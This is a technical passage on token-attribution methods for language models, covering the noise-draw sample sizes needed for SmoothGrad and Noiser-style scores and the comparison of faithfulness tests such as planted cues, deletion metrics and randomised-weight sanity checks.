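An error of 45% is enough to put tokens in the wrong order. Suppose the gradient for "James" is 20% longer than the gradient for "sport". With ten independent draws for each token, "sport" would get the higher score in about 29% of repetitions, compared with less than 1% with 200 draws.

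### The signed mean

The mean output change is much harder to estimate when the noise is small. Its expected value is ½σ² tr(Hᵢᵢ), but each draw also contains the slope term gᵢ · ε, which averages to zero only over many draws. If the gradient has length 1, the trace of the Hessian is 1 and σ = 0.1, the expected change is 0.005. A single draw has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is 20 times the expected change. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the expected change, or 0.0005, takes (0.1/0.0005)² = 40,000 draws.

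With only ten draws, the standard error is 0.032 and the score has the wrong sign about 44% of the time. Smaller noise makes this worse, because the expected change shrinks in proportion to σ², while the random part shrinks only in proportion to σ. At σ = 0.01, the same accuracy requires four million draws. Noiser (Ghasemi Madani et al.) averages signed drops over ten noise vectors, so chance could determine much of its ranking for prompts where k_min is small enough that the output is nearly linear.

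Pairing each noise vector with its negative removes the slope term exactly:

½[f(x + ε) + f(x − ε)] − f(x) ≈ ½ εᵀHε

Here the noise is on one token and H is that token's block of the Hessian. The remaining term has a standard deviation of σ²‖H‖/√2, where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. After m pairs, the relative error is

√(2/m) · ‖H‖ / |tr H|

The error no longer depends on the gradient or the noise scale. If ‖H‖ is 1 in the example, 200 pairs give an error of 10%, which means 400 runs instead of 40,000. The gain depends on how the curvature is spread across directions. If f curves equally in all 768 directions, ‖H‖ is 0.036 and a single pair gives an error of about 5%. If upward and downward curvature nearly cancel, so that ‖H‖ is 10 while the trace is still 1, an error of 10% takes 20,000 pairs.

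Pairing doesn't remove rounding errors. In bfloat16, an expected change of 0.005 is barely larger than the rounding step, so the model should run in a more precise format for this estimate.

### The whole gradient from output changes

Multiplying each output change by its noise vector and dividing by σ² gives an estimate of SmoothGrad without a backward pass. For a linear f with gradient g, one draw gives u(u · g), where u = ε/σ. Its average is g. Its average squared length is (D + 2)‖g‖², and subtracting ‖g‖² leaves the expected squared error of one draw, (D + 1)‖g‖². After n draws, the relative error is therefore

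√((D + 1)/n)

With 7,680 coordinates and 50 draws, the typical error is 12.4 times as long as the gradient. Reducing it to 10% of the gradient's length takes about 768,000 runs. For a linear function, changing one coordinate at a time would give the exact gradient in 7,681 runs, and a single backward pass would also give it.

Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) derive the same error formula in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* and prove that the number of draws must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. They ran 10,000 simulations with a linear function of 32 inputs. With 128 draws, the relative error was below one half in only about half of the simulations, which fits the relative error of 0.51 given by the formula.

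The error also distorts the token scores. Suppose "James" accounts for the entire gradient and the other nine tokens for none of it. After 50 draws, the estimated gradient for "James" has a typical length of 4.05‖g‖, compared with 3.92‖g‖ for each of the others. This 3% difference is only slightly larger than the random variation in the lengths, so an irrelevant token could easily rank first.

The signed token score, the dot product of gradient and embedding, needs fewer draws because it is a single number. If only that token is noisy, the relative error is √((1 + 1/c²)/n), where n is the number of draws and c is the cosine of the angle between the token's gradient and its embedding. An error of 10% takes 500 draws when c = 0.5 and 10,100 when c = 0.1. If f is nearly linear, two runs per token are enough to get this score, without random noise. One run uses the embedding lengthened by 1%,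 the other uses it shortened by 1%, and the score is the first output minus the second, divided by 0.02.

### SmoothGrad

Each backward pass returns all D slopes, whereas a forward pass returns one number. For small noise, the gradient at a noisy input is about g + Hε, where H is now the Hessian for the whole prompt. SmoothGrad's expected squared error after n draws is therefore

σ²‖H‖²/n

If f is linear, the error is zero and a single draw is enough. If the gradient and the Hessian both have norm 1 and σ = 0.1, the error after 50 draws is 1.4%. Estimating from 50 output changes instead would give an error of more than 1,200%.

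Even if the noise isn't small, the squared error is VarGrad summed over all coordinates and divided by n. VarGrad and SmoothGrad use the same gradients, so VarGrad gives SmoothGrad's standard error without computing more gradients.

Estimating the average slope from output changes can be more precise than SmoothGrad. For f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) at x = 0 with σ = 0.01, the average slope is 1, but the slopes have a standard deviation of about 7.1. After 50 draws, SmoothGrad's standard error is 1.0, as large as the average slope. The standard error from output changes is only 0.22, because the sine term barely affects the output. This function has only one input, however. With 7,680 coordinates, output changes would be more precise only if the variance of the slopes exceeded roughly 7,700 times the squared length of the average gradient.

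### Paired and shared draws

Pairing helps each estimator to a different degree:

| Score | Main source of error for small noise | Effect of adding the opposite noise vector |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change | Slope term gᵢ · ε | Cancels it |
| Mean squared change | Random amount of noise along the gradient | None, since the square is the same |
| SmoothGrad | Change in the gradient, Hε | Cancels it |
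| Gradient from output changes | Noise in directions other than the gradient | None, but the error from curvature cancels |

For a quadratic function, averaging one pair of gradients, taken with noise ε and −ε, gives SmoothGrad exactly. Pairing doesn't help in the sine example, because the slopes at ε and −ε are identical.

*ZOO-Prune* (2025) uses paired output changes to estimate which image tokens a vision-language model doesn't need. It avoids gradients because backpropagating through a large model at each use would take too much computation. Its formula requires 2m evaluations for m random directions.

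When only one token is noisy at a time, using the same noise vectors for every token doesn't reduce the number of runs. It can make comparisons between tokens more precise, but only if their gradients point in similar directions. For a linear f, the squared output changes for two tokens have a correlation of cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their gradients. If the cosine is 0.5 and the tokens have similar scores, sharing noise vectors reduces the standard error of the difference between the scores by 13%. For two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions, cos²θ averages 1/768, so sharing makes almost no difference.

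For unpaired signed means, the correlation is cos θ, which can be negative. If the two gradients have the same length and point in opposite directions, sharing noise samples makes the standard error of the difference 41% larger. Averaging over pairs removes the slope term and so avoids this increase.

When all tokens are noisy in the same run, each token needs its own noise vector. Adding the same vector to every embedding would change the output by ε times the sum of all the gradients, so we couldn't separate the effects of individual tokens, however many runs we used.

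### Published bounds and experiments

Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad is within a distance r of its expected value with probability 1 − δ if

n ≥ C(M/r)² ln(D/δ)

M is again the length of the longest gradient, and C is an unspecified constant. The proof requires every coordinate to have an error below r/√D, which would take D times as many draws as the result allows. The result still holds, because the expected squared error is at most M²/n in any number of dimensions. A hundred draws therefore bring the typical error down to M/10 or less. This can still be large compared with SmoothGrad itself. In the sine example, M is 11, so the typical error could be as large as 1.1, while the average slope is 1.

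Their bound for C-LIME, which fits a line to the noisy outputs, has an extra factor of D. It also grows as σ shrinks, eventually by a factor of 64 each time σ is halved. In their experiments, however, convergence was faster with smaller noise, and they suspect that the worst-case steps in the proof explain the mismatch. The fit recovers a linear function's slopes exactly from D + 1 draws at any noise scale, and most smooth functions look more linear as the noise shrinks, so the bound is too pessimistic.

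In those experiments, C-LIME and SmoothGrad agreed after about 100 draws, far fewer than the bounds suggest, but the networks had only 2 to 15 inputs. With 7,680 coordinates, the noise-weighted average of output changes would still have a relative error of almost 900% after 100 draws, so we can't use this result to decide how many output changes to average for a language model.

For SmoothGrad on images, Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 draws, judging by eye. *SAM* (2020) numerically compared maps from 50 draws with maps from 100, 200, 500 and 800. The maps were nearly identical for robust classifiers but consistently less similar for ordinary ones. Smoother gradients in the robust classifiers would explain the difference. The number of draws needed may therefore vary between models, even on the same image.

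*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) reports a similar check for expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over randomly chosen baselines. On a synthetic dataset, the scores stabilized after 100 to 200 samples.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, study averages of gradients and of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any average of independent values within a fixed range R. To keep the error of one score below t with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to take

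n = R² ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For gradients, the bound on R is a product of the sizes of all the weight matrices, which can be huge. One version of LRP has R = 1, so 185 draws guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% probability. But these scores add up to at most 1, so the average score over 100 tokens is at most 0.01, and an error of 0.1 would be at least ten times that. Guaranteeing an error below 0.001 would take 1.8 million draws. Another version of LRP has an R of almost 800,000 for a ten-layer network, so its guarantee is of no practical use either.

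They also measured convergence on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. For each photograph, they averaged the scores from two separate sets of noisy copies and took the distance between the two averages. For ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise, the median distances were this many times as large as for the version of LRP with R = 1:

| Draws in each average | Squared gradient | Gradient × input |
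|---|---|---|
| 25 | 447 | 337 |
| 50 | 546 | 338 |
| 100 | 655 | 338 |

Most of this gap comes from the different scales of the scores. After Binder and colleagues rescaled each average to length 1, the figures for the squared gradient fell to between 2.2 and 3.1.

Down the columns, the figure for gradient × input stays constant, so its error shrinks at the same rate as LRP's. The figure for the squared gradient rises by almost half. If LRP's error halves between 25 and 100 draws, as theory predicts, the squared gradient's error falls by only about 27%. This would happen if a few draws with very steep slopes dominated the average. SmoothGrad-Squared may need more draws than SmoothGrad, at least on networks like this one.

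### Costs for a prompt of 100 tokens

A prompt of 100 tokens with 768 coordinates each has 76,800 coordinates. The table uses the same example values as above, with σ = 0.1 and gradient, trace and Hessian norm all equal to 1:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | None |
| SmoothGrad, 50 draws | 50 | 50 | 1.4% |
| Occlusion | 101 | 0 | None |
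| Mean squared change, 10 draws per token | 1,001 | 0 | 45% |
| Mean squared change, 200 draws per token | 20,001 | 0 | 10% |
| Mean change, 200 pairs per token | 40,001 | 0 | 10% |
| Mean change, 40,000 draws per token | 4,000,001 | 0 | 10% |
| Whole gradient from output changes | 7,680,101 | 0 | 10% |

The errors account only for random sampling, and they apply to different quantities. Noiser would take 11,001 forward passes for this prompt if it repeated its search for each of the ten noise vectors, or 2,001 if it searched only once.

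When the noise is small, one backward pass gives exactly the same ranking as the mean squared change, so running 20,001 forward passes to estimate that change makes little sense. Measuring output changes is worthwhile when the noise is large enough that the gradient predicts them poorly, or when the software can't compute gradients.

In a model that processes text from left to right, noise on token 60 doesn't change the hidden states of the first 59 tokens, so the program can reuse them from the clean run. Averaged over all positions, this cuts the computation for one-token noise and occlusion roughly in half. SmoothGrad can't reuse hidden states this way when it adds noise to every token.

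### When to stop

The number of draws should depend on the comparison that matters. Telling "James" from "the" may take five draws, while telling "James" from "LeBron" may take thousands. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for the number of draws needed to separate two scores:

n = (1.96 / difference)² × (sᵢ² + sₖ²)

Here sᵢ and sₖ are the standard deviations of single draws for the two tokens, and 1.96 corresponds to a 5% error rate. They suggest using about 10% more draws to avoid narrowly missing the target. If two tokens have mean drops of 0.20 and 0.15, and single draws have a standard deviation of 0.10, the formula gives 31 draws per token, or 34 with the margin. For drops of 0.16 and 0.15, it gives about 770, or 850 with the margin.

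Adding draws until the ranking looks settled makes errors more likely, because each extra check is another chance for a random difference to appear significant. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. The first is a sequential test, which sets a stricter threshold so that the user can check the results at any time. The second is to discard the draws for two tokens whenever a test fails to separate them, then draw a new, larger set for both. In their experiments, both methods kept the error rate within the chosen limit, and the second usually needed fewer draws.

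These methods were tested on SHAP and LIME explanations of classifiers for tabular data. On a credit dataset, ordinary sampling could not establish even the top-ranked feature at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the inputs.

For token scores, a practical procedure is:

1. Decide which ranking matters, for example the top three tokens, and set a maximum number of runs.
2. Take about 20 draws per token and save the result of every draw. With paired noise, count the average of each pair as one draw.
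3. Compute each token's standard error. If the tokens share noise vectors, compute the difference between two tokens for each draw, and use the standard error of those differences.
4. Apply the formula to the closest pair of tokens whose order matters, and add 10%. With shared noise vectors, replace sᵢ² + sₖ² by the variance of the differences.
5. Take that many new draws with a new random seed, and leave the first 20 out of the final average.
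6. Repeat the final computation with another seed. Report the standard errors, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings and how many of the top three tokens they share.
7. If the order that matters is still uncertain, discard the draws for the tokens concerned and take a larger new set. When the budget runs out, report those tokens as tied.

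## Testing whether the scores reflect what the model uses

With enough noise draws, an importance score is nearly the same on every run, but it can still be wrong about which tokens the language model uses. Checking this is hard because nobody knows those tokens in advance. It makes sense to start with cases built so that the right answer is known.

### Planted cues and distractors

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial cues in three datasets of film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They inserted two new tokens into copies of some training examples and set the labels based on those tokens. In the simplest version, one token always meant label 0 and the other label 1. In one of two harder versions, a token determined the label only if a third token was also present. In the other, the order of the two tokens determined the label.

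They then confirmed that the models used the cues. Models trained with a cue were right at least 99.7% of the time on test examples where only the cue gave away the label. Models trained without it got 50%. A faithful method should therefore rank the cue tokens first. The measure is precision, the share of the top one or two places that the cue tokens occupy. These are averages over the nine combinations of dataset and cue:

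| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Mean of the gradient's coordinates | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The best method for BERT is among the worst for the LSTM, so a method that works well on one model may not work well on another. A method can also work well on an easy cue but do worse on a harder one. On the LSTM, gradient × input found the single-token cue every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long reviews when the cue depended on a third token.

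The first and last rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce each vector to one number. A comparison that averages or sums the coordinates of SmoothGrad's gradient could therefore make SmoothGrad look bad for a reason unrelated to smoothing. Bastings and colleagues tested neither SmoothGrad nor noise on single tokens.

Planting a cue in the prompt takes much less compute than training a large language model on planted cues. For example, the prompt "Tarvo Lindqual plays curling. Tarvo Lindqual professionally plays the sport of" uses an invented name. If the model answers "curling" only when the prompt includes the first sentence, the word "curling" in that sentence should score near the top.

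The LongRA prompts contain a natural version of this test, since a model can hardly name Tokyo without using "Japan". Ghasemi Madani and colleagues added up the scores in the prompts about countries and capitals. Noiser gave the country and the word "capital" a higher total than any other method did, and gave little to the unrelated sentence about a dream. But these totals, like the answerability score, favor methods that spread their scores unevenly. The dream sentence may also affect the model even though people consider it irrelevant. Deleting it and measuring the probability of "Tokyo" again would show whether it does.

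### Removing the important tokens, or everything else

Deletion tests work on ordinary prompts. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the target output after removing the highest-scoring tokens. Sufficiency measures how well the output holds up when only those tokens remain. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras divide both drops by the drop for an input of zeros, which makes results from different models easier to compare:

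comprehensiveness = (p − p_without) / (p − p_zero)

sufficiency = 1 − (p − p_only) / (p − p_zero)

Here p is the probability for the full prompt, and the other three are the probabilities without the top tokens, with only the top tokens, and with zeros. If the probability rises, the drop counts as zero.

Suppose that "basketball" has a probability of 0.80 on the full prompt and 0.05 on zeros, and that two methods pick different top tokens:

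| Top three tokens | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "LeBron", "James", "sport" | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| "professionally", "plays", "sport" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The two measures can also diverge. If either half of the name is enough to identify the athlete, keeping "James" and "sport" preserves the answer (high sufficiency), but removing them changes little because "LeBron" is still there (low comprehensiveness). This combination is a sign of redundant tokens.

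The number of tokens to remove is arbitrary, so Zhao and Aletras average over 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text. A more serious problem is that "James sport" isn't a sentence, and an unfamiliar input may lower the model's output just because it is unfamiliar. Noisy embeddings have the same problem.

Removing whole sentences leaves grammatical text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does this with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) prompts the model with only the selected sentences, and a second model judges whether the new answer implies the original one. This test also works for models that return only text. Neither test can compare the importance of tokens within a sentence, such as "LeBron" and "James".

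Another remedy is to train the model on inputs with missing tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model trained to fill in masked tokens. Masking a token is a fair way to remove it from this model's input, because the model learned in training that a masked position holds no information. Its training did not include Gaussian noise, so noisy embeddings are still unlike the inputs it was trained on.

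### Masking parts of an embedding

Ordinary deletion tests treat all removed tokens alike, whether they scored 0.9 or 0.3. The soft versions by Zhao and Aletras, which Noiser's evaluation also used, instead mask random coordinates of each embedding, and the token's score determines how many. If a token scores 0.9 and its embedding has 768 coordinates, the sufficiency test keeps about 691 of them and the comprehensiveness test keeps about 77.

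To compare the soft and hard tests, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each one rated the scores from a real attribution method above random scores. They used five methods and four text classification tasks:

| Test | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 39% | 53% |
| Sufficiency | 35% | 46% |

They conclude that the soft versions are better. But a coin toss would give 50%, and even the best of the four tests rates real scores above random ones only slightly more often than that. Ties count against a test, which may explain some of the figures below 50%. The five methods may also be little better than random on these tasks. Either way, the comparison only weakly supports using the soft tests to rank methods.

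### The advantage of high scores

A method that gives every token a score of 0.9 doesn't distinguish the tokens that matter from those that don't, but it can still do well on both soft tests. The soft sufficiency test keeps 90% of every embedding, so the output may hardly change, and the soft comprehensiveness test removes 90%, so the output changes a lot. If the method gave every token 0.1 instead, it would do badly on both.

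In *Grad-ELLM*, Huang and Chan (2026) identified this flaw and proposed a correction. Before the test, they raise all of a text's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.36 without changing their order. With the averages matched, every method keeps the same expected number of words. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve. Unlike Zhao and Aletras, they keep or blank each token as a whole.

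The correction changes the ranking considerably. These are their sufficiency results for a Llama model on film reviews:

| Method | Words kept in the original test | Original result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.572 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.557 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 19 | 0.091 | 0.384 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.412 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.401 |
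| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.420 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.384 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.526 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.398 |

Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing blanks a token inside the model and measures the effect on the model's internal representations. In the original test, the two methods that kept the most words came first and the two that kept the fewest came last. After the correction, attention rose from eighth place to third, and layer gradient × activation fell from third to joint last.

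Random scores still rank near the top, which is a bad sign for the corrected test too. Averaged over five datasets, they come second on both tests with Llama and first on comprehensiveness with Mistral. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral spreads its reliance over many tokens. Another possible reason is that the correction equalises only the average score, so two methods can still differ in how many tokens they are almost certain to keep and how many they leave to chance.

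In a further experiment, Huang and Chan saved the model's attention weights from the original text and reused them for the masked text. Random scores then came last on sufficiency for both models, so their earlier success was probably due in large part to how the masking disturbed attention. Grad-ELLM fell to seventh of nine. Its results in the main comparison also benefit from tuning, because Huang and Chan chose its number of layers for each dataset and model using these same metrics.

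Ordinary deletion was better at detecting random scores. Huang and Chan removed tokens 5% at a time, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and recorded how often the predicted label changed. On Llama, it changed 29% of the time with Value Zeroing, 28% with attention, 24% with ReAGent and 23% with random scores, averaged over three classification datasets and all steps. On Mistral, ReAGent did slightly worse than random. Zhao and Shan had supported ReAGent mainly with soft tests.

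Noiser's lead also depends on the soft tests. The published results don't show how much of that lead would remain after the correction, because Ghasemi Madani and colleagues don't report each method's average score. Repeating the comparison would take little work, since it needs no new attributions. It should include two controls, random scores and the same score for every token, and a test on which either control does well shouldn't decide the ranking.

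### When the test resembles the method

A test that damages embeddings may favour a method that also damages them. The clearest case is occlusion, which ranks tokens by the effect of replacing them with a zero vector. If the comprehensiveness test replaces one token in the same way, occlusion scores highest by definition. Huang and Chan make a similar point about Value Zeroing, which they expect to be nearly optimal when a deletion test measures changes in probability. They counted changed labels partly to weaken this advantage.

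The overlap is less direct for noise methods. If a soft test keeps each coordinate with probability q, the mask changes a coordinate with value x by −(1 − q)x on average, with a standard deviation of |x|√(q(1 − q)). The average change resembles partial occlusion, and the random variation around it resembles noise. If the model's output is sensitive to any random disturbance of a token's embedding, that token will therefore tend to score high with Noiser and produce a large change in the test.

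A method that resembles a test doesn't necessarily do well on it, since occlusion did worse than gradient × input on Known. But some tests resemble Noiser even more closely. Zhao and Aletras describe an existing metric called sensitivity, which adds noise to the top tokens and finds the smallest amount that changes the prediction. Noiser uses almost the same search to set its noise scale. Zhao and Aletras also tried Gaussian noise in their own soft tests, but dropped it because masking worked better and the noise was probably too sensitive to its standard deviation.

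A noise method should therefore also pass a test that doesn't damage the embeddings, such as planting cues or replacing words. If "LeBron" and "James" score high and "professionally" scores low, changing the name to "Lionel Messi" should change the answer, but changing "professionally" to "currently" should not.

### Retraining and random weights

Most of the early tests of SmoothGrad used image classifiers. Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels and retrained the network on the altered images, so that a drop in accuracy couldn't be just the result of the network never having seen images with missing pixels. If the removed pixels were important, accuracy should fall sharply.

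Most methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, did no better than removing pixels at random. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did better. SmoothGrad's cleaner maps were therefore no better at identifying informative pixels.

But retraining tests a different network from the one the scores explain. If two regions of an image carry the same information and the original network used only one, a retrained network can learn to use the other, which would make a correct explanation look wrong. Retraining a large language model for every attribution method is also far too expensive. Researchers have tried retraining small LSTM text classifiers, and Bastings and colleagues report that the results depended on the task.

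*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the paper that defined VarGrad, introduced a check that requires much less computation. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't reflect what the network learned. Plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation failed, although it had produced the sharpest maps in the original SmoothGrad experiments.

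The same check works for tokens. One computes the scores with the trained model and again with random weights, and the Spearman correlation between the two sets should be low. If the embedding table is not randomized too, methods that multiply by the embedding can still give large scores to embeddings with large norms. A method that fails the check can be ruled out, but passing proves little because even a poor method can depend on the weights.

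### SmoothGrad on language models

*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* is the most thorough comparison for language models. Ding and Koehn tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on a Transformer, an LSTM and a QRNN, which is a faster relative of the LSTM. They took the dot product of each gradient with the token's embedding, and averaged SmoothGrad over 30 draws.

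The plausibility test relies on grammar. In "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb should be singular, because its subject is "consultant". The highest-scoring noun should match the verb the model predicts in number, even when that prediction is wrong. Two of the four datasets test singular and plural, and the other two test whether a pronoun agrees in gender with a person mentioned earlier. To separate grammar from word choice, the researchers replaced the model's final layer with one that predicts only number or gender.

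For faithfulness, they measured consistency. Replacing "nun" and "son" with "woman" and "boy" should leave the pattern of scores similar, and so should switching to a smaller model trained to imitate the first. The table gives averages over the datasets, with consistency as a Pearson correlation:

| Model | Method | Right noun on top | Consistency after replacing nouns | Consistency with smaller model |
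|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Plain gradient | 68% | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 92% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Transformer | Integrated gradients | 80% | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| LSTM | Plain gradient | 36% | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 88% | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 79% | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| QRNN | Plain gradient | 47% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 64% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
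| QRNN | Integrated gradients | 75% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

SmoothGrad does best on all three measures for the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. On the QRNN, it is less consistent than the plain gradient, so averaging over noise doesn't always make scores more consistent.

The consistency figures are only indirect evidence of faithfulness. A method that always gave the first word the highest score would be perfectly consistent, but its scores would reveal nothing about the model. The smaller model may also reach the same predictions in a different way, in which case faithful scores for the two models should differ. The grammar test is harder to pass by accident, but it assumes that the model relies on the nouns a linguist would choose.

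The noise setting is also hard to copy. Ding and Koehn set the variance σ² to 0.15 times the norm of the embedding matrix. Taken literally, this formula makes the variance grow with vocabulary size, even if the individual embeddings stay the same. They chose the setting on a small development set, and a new model needs its own sweep of noise levels.

There is little more recent evidence. The GrAInS comparison, which ranked SmoothGrad between the plain gradient and integrated gradients, is only indirect, and the evaluations of Grad-ELLM and Noiser leave SmoothGrad out. Overall, the evidence reasonably supports preferring SmoothGrad to a single gradient on a Transformer, but it doesn't establish how SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and measuring output changes under noise rank against each other.

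### When noise, gradient and occlusion scores disagree

Different scoring methods can disagree sharply about the same word. For one film review, Bastings and colleagues found that "eastwood" had the highest score by gradient length, the lowest by gradient × input and LIME, and a middling one by integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier was reacting to names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

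Some disagreements disappear once the methods use the same target output, the same way of reducing vectors to one number and enough noise draws. Those that remain often have a cause that one can test:

| Scores for a token | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Small gradient, large effect of strong noise and occlusion | The output is flat near the prompt | Use a logit difference as the target, and try several noise scales |
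| Large gradient, small effect of strong noise and occlusion | The output fluctuates over very short distances | See whether SmoothGrad shrinks as the noise grows |
| Large effect of strong noise, small effect of occlusion | The noise imitates another word or hides information from other tokens | Replace the token with several ordinary words |
| Small effect of noise, large effect of occlusion | The noise is too weak, or the model reacts to the blank itself | Increase the noise, and replace the token instead of blanking it |
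| Small scores everywhere for a token that seems essential | Another token carries the same information | Change both tokens together |

The last row is a reminder that agreement isn't proof, since all three methods usually consider one token at a time.

The three scores measure different things, so the choice between them should depend on the purpose, not on an average or a majority vote. Occlusion and word replacement give the most direct evidence of whether "James" is necessary for the model's answer, and a large gradient doesn't outweigh them. The gradient is the right measure of whether a tiny change to the embedding could alter the answer, even if deleting the word has no effect. If replacing the word with several alternatives also gives mixed results, one can claim only that the answer depends on "James" under some changes and not others, and should specify which.
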